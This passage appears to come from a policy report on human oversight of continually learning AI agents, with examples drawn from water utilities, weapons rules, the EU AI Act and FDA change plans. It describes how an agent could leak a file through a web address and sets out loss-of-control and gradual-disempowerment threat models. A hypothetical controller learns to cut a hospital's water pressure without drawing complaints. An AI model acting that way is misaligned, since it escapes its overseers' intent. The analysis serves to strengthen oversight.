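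With software agents, the danger may lie in a combination of steps. Neither reading a private file nor opening a web page changes anything, but an agent could leak the file by putting its contents in the web address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that asks for approval when an agent has read data and then tries to contact an unapproved address. In recordings of 29 attacks, it would have stopped the harmful action in all 29, while a simpler rule that looked only at whether each step read or changed something would have stopped it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. It caught all 11 extra attacks because it treated opening web pages as a possible leak, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

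### Removing what the model learned

If the sensor in district 7 failed ten days ago, restoring the last checkpoint from before the failure would remove what the controller learned from the false readings, along with everything useful it learned from 60 updates. The utility may prefer to remove only the effect of the false readings, which researchers call machine unlearning.

The most reliable method is to return to that checkpoint and repeat the ten days of training without the false readings. Shortcuts try to subtract their effect from the current weights. Suppose the controller keeps an estimate w of normal pressure, and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new reading y:

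new w = 0.9w + 0.1y

A reading that is 2 bar too low pulls the estimate down by 0.2 bar. After ten accurate readings, only 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.07 bar, of that error remains. Adding back the original 0.2 bar then would make the estimate 0.13 bar too high.

Engineers can calculate the right correction here because each reading has a separate effect. In a neural network, the effect of an update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced, so a false reading also changes what the model learns from every later reading. Subtracting the false reading's effect is therefore usually an approximation. Storing new learning separately, as WeightRec does, avoids this difficulty, but only if engineers start doing so before the bad data arrives.

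Even repeating the training may not remove every trace. The faulty controller ran the network during those ten days, so accurate readings from other districts also reflect its mistakes. The utility could leave out the whole period, but it might then lose its only recent data on a heatwave.

Tests also can't prove that the effect of the false readings is gone. Bakman and colleagues showed that two models can respond identically to every input and still change very differently after the next update. A controller that seems to have forgotten the false readings might therefore relearn the same bad behavior unusually quickly.

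The lesson may also have spread to the controller's notes, or to the other nine regions if they share updates. To trace it, the utility needs records made at the time that show which readings went into each version, which notes that version wrote, and which commands it sent. *Always-On Agents* argues that, for agents in general, later rollback is impossible even in principle without a record of what each action affected.

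## Competition and dependence: why people are removed and are hard to put back

Spare pumps, careful records and staff who can run a network by hand all cost money, and so does making a controller wait for approval. A company that does without them can charge less or respond faster, as long as nothing goes wrong. Competition can therefore push companies to take people out of the loop, and after a few years they may find it hard to bring people back.

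### Why each company removes review

Suppose companies A and B run automated water networks for towns, and each earns £10 million a year when both require operators to approve risky commands. A company that removes this review can cut its prices and win £5 million of business from a rival that keeps it. Removing the review also leads to accidents that cost an average of £6 million a year. The company bears half of this cost and its rival bears the other half, because towns lose trust in automated networks in general.

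These are the yearly profits in £ million, with A's first:

| | B keeps review | B removes review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| A removes review | 12, 2 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns £2 million more by removing review, and the same is true for B. So both remove it and earn £4 million each, although each would have earned £10 million if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The accidents also harm residents, whose losses don't appear in the table.

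Anything that costs a company more than £2 million a year for removing review reverses the choice:

| Situation | Gain from removing review (£ million a year) |
|---|---|
| As above | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Liability: the company also pays residents £3 million in damages | 5 − 3 − 3 = −1 |
| Shared rule: review is compulsory, with a 10% chance of a £40 million fine | 5 − 3 − 4 = −2 |
| The whole accident cost falls on the company | 5 − 6 = −1 |

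Liability deters companies only if they expect accidents. If managers believe that accidents are half as likely as they are, they will expect to gain £2 million from removing review, even when they are liable for damages or bear the whole cost. The fine would still deter them, because it doesn't depend on an accident. Knight Capital's unenforced trading limit shows that even bearing the whole loss may not be enough to deter a company.

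A shared rule also removes the penalty for waiting. The Flash Crash pause applied to every trader, so none lost business to a faster rival while it lasted. But a rule only does this once it is in force, and the EU has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

Companies could also police themselves. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, suggested that AI developers jointly own an insurance company that sets minimum standards. Each developer would then have a financial reason to check on the others.

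The problem may get worse with more competitors. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that replace workers with AI. Each company keeps all the savings but bears only a small share of the lost consumer spending, and its rivals bear the rest. If ten water companies shared the £6 million accident cost equally, a company that removed review would pay only £0.6 million.

There is some evidence that AI developers themselves face this pressure. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparison of several cases, links competition to shorter timelines for ethical review. But Sienicki and Sienicki caution that competition doesn't always reduce safety, since customers may value reliability. In the example, a company that won only £2 million of business by removing review would lose more than it gained. Many real water utilities have no direct rivals, though they may still have to cut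 costs.

### What companies allow agents to do

Companies surveyed in 2026 differed in how much autonomy they gave AI agents. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesale firm surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking up information. In VentureBeat's August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents, 56% let agents make certain changes to live systems without human review, or were preparing to do so within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the figure was 75% in July. Companies rarely change policy that fast, so part of the drop may reflect differences in who responded.

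The consulting firm EY surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government and found that 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect faults and recover from them (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026). In the past year, 99% had had at least one problem or near miss with an agent that needed intervention or repair. The gap between 41% and 6% is too large to dismiss, even though EY sells advice on this subject and a "near miss" can be minor.

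Many business leaders expect AI agents to become more autonomous. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) surveyed 501 US managers and executives whose organisations were at least piloting agents. Of these, 61% expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them, which would be a move from human in the loop to human on the loop. But 70% didn't feel they could trust and govern agents, and only 39% considered their organisation prepared in risk, security and governance.

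The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that only 2% of AI uses in UK financial firms made decisions fully autonomously in 2024. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) says that 52% of firms in an international survey were experimenting with AI agents by April 2026. The two figures measure different things, and a firm experimenting with agents may still keep a person in the loop.

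### How dependence builds up

When the water utility first installs its controller, its 12 operators can take over at any time. The utility can then come to depend on the controller without anyone deciding to give up control.

1. Staff leave. The controller works well, so the utility doesn't replace operators who retire or move on. If a quarter leave each year, about four remain after four years, enough to have one on duty at a time instead of three. Those who stay get less practice.
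2. Manual procedures lapse. The handbook still describes pumps that engineers have since replaced, and some hand-operated valves have seized up because nobody has turned them.
3. Other systems come to expect machine speed. The electricity supplier gives the utility a discount for adjusting its pumps within seconds when power is scarce. The town approves new housing that the network can supply only with the controller's efficient pumping.
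4. Stopping becomes more expensive than continuing. A day without the controller now means hiring outside engineers, sending water by lorry and paying penalties to the electricity supplier.

The last step changes when it makes sense to use the stop switch. If a fault would cost H when left alone, stopping costs C, and the operators think the fault is real with probability p, stopping is worthwhile only if

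p > C/H

Suppose a fault would cost £1 million. In the first year, stopping the controller costs £50,000, so the operators should stop it if they are more than 5% sure that something is wrong. Five years later, stopping costs £600,000, so they should wait until they are more than 60% sure. They still have a working switch and the authority to use it, but gathering that much evidence takes time, and the fault may grow while they wait. If stopping comes to cost more than the fault would, they should not stop the controller even when they are certain something is wrong.

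Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people can reverse delegation in practice, because an organisation may keep the formal right to switch a system off but have no workable alternative to it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that skills can disappear before the AI arrives. If people expect AI to take over a job, fewer of them train for it and employers spend less on teaching it, which makes automation more necessary. The paper also points out that a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while human expertise takes years to build. This makes removing people much quicker than bringing them back. If training an operator takes 18 months, the utility can cancel the programme in a day but needs a year and a half to undo the decision.

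### Returning to manual work

Cyberattacks provide the best-documented examples of organisations that suddenly had to work without their computers. These organisations lost ordinary IT systems, not AI controllers, but they faced the same problem of resuming work that machines had taken over.

On 14 May 2021, attackers disabled computers at Ireland's national health service, the Health Service Executive, with ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays. Hospitals went back to paper. Recovery took more than four months, according to SC Media, and early estimates put the total cost at $600 million. Of this, $120 million was for recovery, replacing and upgrading systems, and outside security support. Some of that money bought better systems, so it wasn't purely a cost of the attack. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Report on the Accounts of the Public Services 2021* (2022) lists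 the Defence Forces among the organisations that assisted.

Romanian hospitals recovered much faster. In February 2024, about 100 of them switched to pen and paper after ransomware infected 26. The attackers demanded €160,000, and the authorities refused to pay. Most hospitals were close to normal within five days, with no reported deaths or serious harm to patients, according to Business Today (2026). Staff then spent weeks typing the paper records into the computers, and some data was permanently lost.

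Most of Romania's hospitals had fairly recent copies of their data, which was an important advantage. The Irish attack also hit a whole national health service, so the two recoveries aren't directly comparable.

The ability to work by hand can vary within a single company. BTW Media reports that after a cyberattack in 2019, some parts of the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro kept running with more manual work. Two divisions stopped temporarily because they couldn't connect to their production systems.

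In all these cases, staff still knew their jobs. A doctor without a computer can examine a patient, although finding the patient's history takes longer. A utility whose last experienced operators had left would have to rebuild its knowledge as well as its equipment.

The most direct way to prevent this is to practise. If the utility ran the whole network by hand one day a year, it would find the seized valves and learn what stopping costs. It could then keep enough staff and spare capacity to hold that cost down. But eight extra operators at £60,000 each would cost £480,000 a year, which a competitor could save by not employing them. This is the same dilemma as before, so a regulator may have to require every network to show that it can run by hand for, say, three days.

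### From one loop to a whole society

Some researchers worry that these pressures could eventually leave people unable to correct AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think it could end in human extinction, while others consider such outcomes implausible.

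The report distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer oversee it. Active loss would require a system with the ability, tendency and access to undermine control. The report concluded in February that current systems posed no immediate risk of this, partly because agents failed at long tasks. That judgement is quickly becoming outdated. The report noted that the length of task agents can complete had doubled every seven months on average, and at that rate it would grow 2.7 times in ten months. Since the report was published, Claude models have broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

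Research on active loss of control provides little evidence about the passive kind. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. They left out passive loss of control and covered only models from mid-2025 or earlier.

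*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose influence without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of US national income. Workers can strike, and a government that relies on their taxes has a reason to keep them productive and content. If AI does most of the work, this influence weakens. A state that taxes AI companies' profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to voters, and those companies can use their money to influence the laws that might restrain them.

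The economy could keep growing throughout, which would make the change hard to notice. In the milder version, people stay well off but lose their say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step towards such an outcome needs its own evidence. Starting from a single unreviewed loop, the steps might be these:

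| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. An organisation removes review to save time or money. | Strong. Many companies already do this, and Claude Code made automated review its default. |
| 2. Competitors follow because waiting costs them business. | Partial. Models predict it and some case studies support it, but many companies still restrict agents. |
| 3. Skills and procedures lapse, and stopping becomes very costly. | Partial. Cyberattacks show how costly a sudden return to manual work can be. In one clinical study, doctors' unaided tumour detection fell by about 6% after months of using AI. |
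| 4. Many organisations fail together because they share a model or depend on one another. | Partial. It has happened with trading programs, but not yet with AI agents running essential services. |
| 5. Governments, courts and voters lose the means or the motive to reverse the arrangement. | Argument only. |
| 6. The loss becomes permanent. | Argument only. A long failure to recover would not prove it. |

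The number of steps helps explain why experts disagree so much. If each step had a 50% chance of following from the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 1.6% chance of occurring. At 80% per step, the chance would be 26%. Moderate differences over each step could therefore lead two people to very different conclusions about the whole chain. Neither figure is an estimate of the real risk, and other routes could lead to the same outcome.

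### Doubts about the argument

Critics have good reasons to doubt the later steps, because institutions have often regained control after failures. Ireland and Romania restored their hospital systems, and US share prices recovered from the Flash Crash within the hour. Sienicki and Sienicki list aviation, nuclear energy and medicine among the fields that developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards. This record makes permanent loss of control much less likely than a chain of worrying steps might suggest. But these recoveries relied on people and systems that were still working, such as Ireland's Defence Forces. If a failure affected most organisations at once, far less help would be available.

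Companies also restrict AI where mistakes are expensive. In a survey reported by Fortune (2025), 43% of respondents trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or noncore work. The payoff table predicts this caution when a company bears most of the cost of its mistakes. This caution may not last as agents become more reliable. If accidents in the example became half as common, the gain from removing review would rise from £2 million to £3.5 million. Removing review might then be right for everyday safety, but it would still increase dependence.

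A third objection is that most loops are local. A faulty water controller can burst pipes and make people ill, but it can't take over a country. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) classifies loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to end. A fault that drains two tanks before the morning shift refills them is a "deviation", the mildest degree. One that poisons a region's water but ends when operators disconnect the controller is severe but still "bounded". Only harm that is both severe and persistent counts as "strict" loss of control.

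Local failures can still coincide if many organisations use the same supplier. The Bank of England found that a third of AI uses in UK finance came from outside suppliers. If one of ten regions loses its controller, the other nine can send water and engineers, but a bad update to a controller they all share could leave none of them able to help.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual argument also assumes uninterrupted progress in AI while human influence declines. That may not be realistic, because AI depends on power stations, chip factories and stable governments. If AI damaged the institutions that maintain these, its progress could stall, which might give people time to regain control. But the damage could also make recovery harder, because people need the same power stations and governments to rebuild.

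## What weapons rules and AI laws require of human control

A rule that binds every competitor takes away the advantage of being the first to remove human control. But the rule has to specify what people must be able to do, and lawmakers often require only that human control be "appropriate", "effective" or "meaningful". Governments have argued over such words longest when discussing weapons.

The military case for removing people rests mainly on speed. Suppose a ship's radar detects a low-flying missile coming over the horizon 25 kilometres away. At 700 metres a second, the missile arrives in 36 seconds, about a sixth of the time that the water operators need to stop their controller. For decades, navies and air-defence units have therefore used weapons that can find and shoot at incoming missiles automatically while a crew watches.

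### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In one mode an operator approves each shot, and in another the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two Patriot batteries with people at the controls killed three allied airmen: the two crew of a British Tornado in March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 in April.

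The British Ministry of Defence's Tornado inquiry, published in 2004, found that the battery's computer had classified the returning aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria for that class were too broad, and the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew had less information about the wider situation. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and chose to do so.

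The crew had authority, a working control and a little time. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 made a different error. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), they meant only to ready their launchers in case a suspected missile proved real, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

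The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If every mission had passed within range and the software had mistaken one in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones. About 82% of the alarms would then have been false, so it was dangerous to train crews to trust the software, even if it was right about 99.9% of aircraft.

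### What US policy requires

The US defence department's policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This doesn't require a human in the loop. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgement suits every situation. A commander could exercise judgement by choosing where and when to switch a weapon on, and leave each shot to the machine.

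Other parts of the directive are more specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from these reviews supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Supervisors have the least time to intervene in these systems.

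The directive also requires retesting if machine learning changes how a weapon operates, to show that the weapon is still safe and works as intended. A weapon that updated its weights every four hours would need six rounds of testing a day, so in practice the rule favours freezing the weights before a mission.

The department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Because the directive is department policy rather than law, the department can change it without a vote in Congress, although a 2023 law requires it to notify Congress within 30 days of any change.

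### The UN talks of 2026

An international agreement would be harder for one government to rewrite. Countries have been discussing one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 of them have ratified. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by the group of government experts responsible for the talks, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It recommended several measures that also make sense for a civilian controller:

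- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself.
- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself.
- Prevent a weapon from making major changes to its own mission parameters, for example by learning while in use, unless a person is involved.
- Review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon selects and engages targets.

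The last two together would have addressed much of the problem with learning. A weapon could have updated its image recognition in the field, but any update that significantly affected its choice of targets would have required a review.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed tighter limits on targets in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one when they get off, so if a commander approves buses as targets at noon, the approval may be out of date when the weapon finds one at 2 p.m. A tank is much less likely to change status.

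The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, without many of these safeguards. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh21, compared the report with a June draft. The experts had removed the limit on the number of attacks, the bar on changing targets or mission parameters without human approval, the review of modifications, and a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires.

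The Washington Post reported that the US and Russia had forced out several safeguards, including human review of targets chosen by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) adds that diplomats from the two countries made intensive revisions in the last 15 hours of the talks. The Post relied on anonymous sources, but some of the arguments took place in open meetings.

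One of those arguments was about learning systems. The June draft required weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Hankyoreh21 reports that Turkey called absolute predictability an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, but that a weapon still had to be predictable. Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainable" were unclear. Israel also argued that the law of war requires commanders to make a reasonable assessment with the information they have, not to foresee everything a weapon will do.

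Turkey's point is correct, since even a weapon that doesn't learn can behave unexpectedly. But it supports setting a measurable standard, such as a maximum error rate under stated conditions, rather than removing the requirement. A commander can't reasonably assess a weapon's likely effects without some basis for predicting them.

The countries also argued about whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". A year earlier, Pakistan had explained that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, while control means being able to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping an attack. Supporters of the first wording feared that the second would allow a machine to exercise control.

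The report did produce an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the description covers a combination of weapons and other technology "capable of" finding a target, selecting it and attacking it with loss of life, all without an operator's intervention. Because the test is capability, the description could cover a system with an automatic mode even while its crew approves every shot. But in a network, the sensor that finds a target and the computer that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, so officials may be unable to say in advance which equipment makes up the weapon or which they need to review.

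Human Rights Watch judged the weakened text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement halfway through the existing treaty's review conference in November (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

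*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night from the viewpoint of a group that campaigns for a treaty. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the proposed text committed countries to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

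Countries at UN talks on AI weapons now have until 2028 to work out a possible accord, but they have not committed to binding rules. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners call it a delay. The outcome adds no binding limit on how a weapon may learn, though the existing law of war still applies to every weapon.

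### Meaningful human control

Many supporters of a treaty want it to require "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase into the weapons debate in 2013, after the UK government had promised to keep weapons under human control without explaining what that involved. The group asked for meaningful control over individual attacks. Later that year it listed three elements:

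1. The people responsible have enough information about the target, the surroundings, the weapon's effects and why the system suggested that target.
2. A person takes a positive action to start the attack.
3. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the result.

The Tornado shooting met the second condition but not the first. The crew took a positive action, but their main information about the target was the computer's mistaken classification.

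Article 36's standard is hard to apply to a weapon that fires many times a minute, because a person would have to understand each attack. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions that don't depend on anyone approving each action. Tracking requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Tracing requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible.

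In the water network, one important reason is a hospital's need for steady pressure. Suppose the approved controller protects the hospital's supply, even when that uses more electricity. The hospital has its own storage tank, so its staff rarely notice when the pressure drops. After 300 updates, the controller has learned that it can save electricity by lowering the pressure there without drawing complaints. It no longer tracks the hospital's need, although nobody changed its instructions.

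A controller can therefore stop tracking human reasons after approval, so the utility has to check tracking again for each version at the update gate. Learning can also improve tracking. If a new clinic opens, a controller that learns to protect the clinic's supply tracks human reasons better than a frozen one that treats the clinic like any other building.

Learning is a bigger problem for tracing. The engineer who approved the first version understood what it could do, but perhaps nobody understands version 301. A manager who knew only that it had passed its tests would be responsible in name only. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition could still hold if someone understood the range of behaviour that learning can produce, which trajectory evaluation is supposed to reveal. Without such evidence, human understanding extends only to the last version that someone studied.

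A system that meets both conditions may still be impossible to stop. An automatic emergency brake can respond to exactly the right reasons, and its designer can understand it completely, even though it acts too fast for any driver to intervene. Meaningful human control in this sense is therefore compatible with very fast systems, but it doesn't guarantee that a person can intervene.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warn in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that a strict standard might forbid a new weapon that kills fewer civilians and gives people more control than bomber crews had in the Second World War. Those crews dropped unguided bombs on targets they could barely see and couldn't redirect the bombs afterwards. This concern is a good reason to compare new weapons with the alternatives. But the comparison is incomplete for a weapon that learns, because, unlike an unguided bomb,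 it may behave differently from one test to the next.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies similar ideas to civilian systems. Most of its duties on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas or electricity. If the pump controller counts as a safety component, these duties apply to it from 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028. In June 2026, the EU approved the postponement to these dates from August 2026 and August 2027.

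Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to override and stop the system, understand its limits, detect unexpected behaviour and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

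These duties must be proportionate to the risk and to the system's autonomy, but Article 14 sets no maximum reaction time or workload. The water operators can stop the controller, but only after it has taken about 105 actions. A regulator could decide that this oversight is effective because the stop button works, or that it is ineffective because a fast-growing fault would become uncontrollable before the operators stopped the controller. The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras. In most cases, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

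Article 15 requires providers of systems that learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This could cover the feedback from the water utility's published demand forecasts. But the article does not distinguish feedback that fades after each update from feedback that grows by 20% each time, and the provider would have to measure which kind it has.

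Article 43 matters most for a system that updates every few hours. Before release, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider usually does this check itself for essential services such as water. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. If every update counted as a substantial modification, the controller would need about 2,190 assessments a year.

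But changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the original assessment are exempt, so the controller might go through all 2,190 versions without another assessment. The effect of this exemption depends heavily on how precisely the provider must describe the changes. A description such as "The weights will adapt to improve pressure control" would permit almost anything, whereas "No version may lose more than 5 points on any of these 40 tests" would give the utility something close to an update gate.

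An unplanned change counts as substantial only if it affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If the controller learns to ignore low readings after rain and becomes unsafe, that could trigger the duty to reassess it, but the provider would first have to notice the change. Article 43 therefore depends on continuous monitoring, which the Act requires separately and which may miss a slow or unfamiliar fault.

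Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is tacitly based on the assumption that systems have clear boundaries at release and fairly stable risks afterwards. They also find its approach to oversight poorly suited to agents meant to operate largely without people. The exception in Article 43 shows that the Act's drafters expected some systems to keep learning. But the exception works best for planned changes to a single system, and an agent that writes its own tools or acquires new data sources may soon do things that its provider never described.

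Responsibility can also become unclear. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent may have had no way to recognise the change, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls the model. Regulators could monitor every copy continuously, but this would be expensive and could expose customers' private data.

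### The FDA's approach to planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed procedure for approving changes in advance. Since a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can ask it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

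1. A description of the planned changes, each specific enough to test.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, evaluating its performance and releasing the update, including what to do if it fails.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release changes that follow it without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application. The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates, so in principle a device could update every four hours.

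The need for evidence may limit how often a system can be updated. Suppose a hospital system warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its plan requires 95% confidence that each new version detects at least 90% of cases. A version that misses none would need 29 cases to pass, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Testing six versions a day would require 174 new cases daily, but a hospital with five sepsis patients a day would take nearly six days to collect enough for one version. It could reuse old cases, but the developers might then select versions that happen to do well on those patients.

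Testing is also easier in medicine than in the water network. Doctors can often establish later whether a patient had sepsis, so the test has a fairly clear right answer, but operators may never learn which pump setting was best during a storm.

The rules differ in who decides whether a changed system is safe:

| Rule | Treatment of weight updates every four hours | Who judges each new version |
|---|---|---|
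| US Directive 3000.09 | New testing if learning changes how the weapon operates | The defence department |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Review if the effect on targeting is significant | The country developing or using the weapon |
| EU AI Act, for a water controller | No new assessment if the provider described the changes in advance | Usually the provider |
| FDA change plan | No new application if the update follows the plan | The manufacturer, using tests the FDA approved |

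The FDA's method fits frequent updates best because the regulator examines the update procedure once, before there is pressure to release the next version. But a manufacturer could follow that procedure perfectly while the device lost an ability that nobody had thought to test.

### Can people do what the rules ask?

All these rules rely on people to set limits, judge test results or stop a system. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. Research on decision aids shows that people struggle to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that their corrections can make its decisions less accurate or less fair.

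Green's second objection is that an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none. A government may adopt a flawed algorithm because an official will check its decisions, and then blame the official when it fails. Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review both. The water utility would have to stage faults and show that its operators can stop them before counting the operators as a safeguard.

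Evidence from coding agents supports this, since testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. But much of Green's evidence concerns people second-guessing predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. An official reviewing such a prediction may never learn whether it was right. An operator who sees a tank overflowing can judge the situation much more easily, but may have less time to do so.

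*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish traces this pattern in the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts emphasised human error even though automation had helped create the conditions for it.

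A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 shows how this can work in law. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and relied on that operator to brake, but the operator was looking at a phone. The board blamed the operator's inattention, but also found that Uber had supervised its operators poorly and done too little to prevent complacency. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

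The operator neglected a duty. But people are bad at watching a car that nearly always drives correctly, and Uber had designed that task. If a court held only the operator responsible, a company would have little reason to change the design.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers often add a person without deciding what the person is for, and identifies nine possible roles. The person might correct errors, take over in an emergency, justify decisions, protect people's dignity, accept responsibility, or slow the process down. The person might also stand in for people generally, keep a job that automation would remove, or help users deal with the system.

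These roles can conflict. If the water operators are there to correct errors, they need time, good displays and freedom from blame for false alarms. If they are there mainly so that someone is accountable, the utility only needs to name a responsible operator for each shift. An operator who slows the controller down may prevent some mistakes but may also delay a command that relieves dangerous pressure. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they intend and to regulate the person and the machine as one system. They also warn against assuming that the combined system will have the strengths of both, since it can also have their weaknesses.

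### Replies from defenders of oversight

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this evidence that people fail, because under a law like Article 14 it can be a reason to reject a system's design. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a person who can't intervene doesn't satisfy it. The article also puts the first duty on the provider, who can change the displays, speed and controls, rather than on the operator who uses them.

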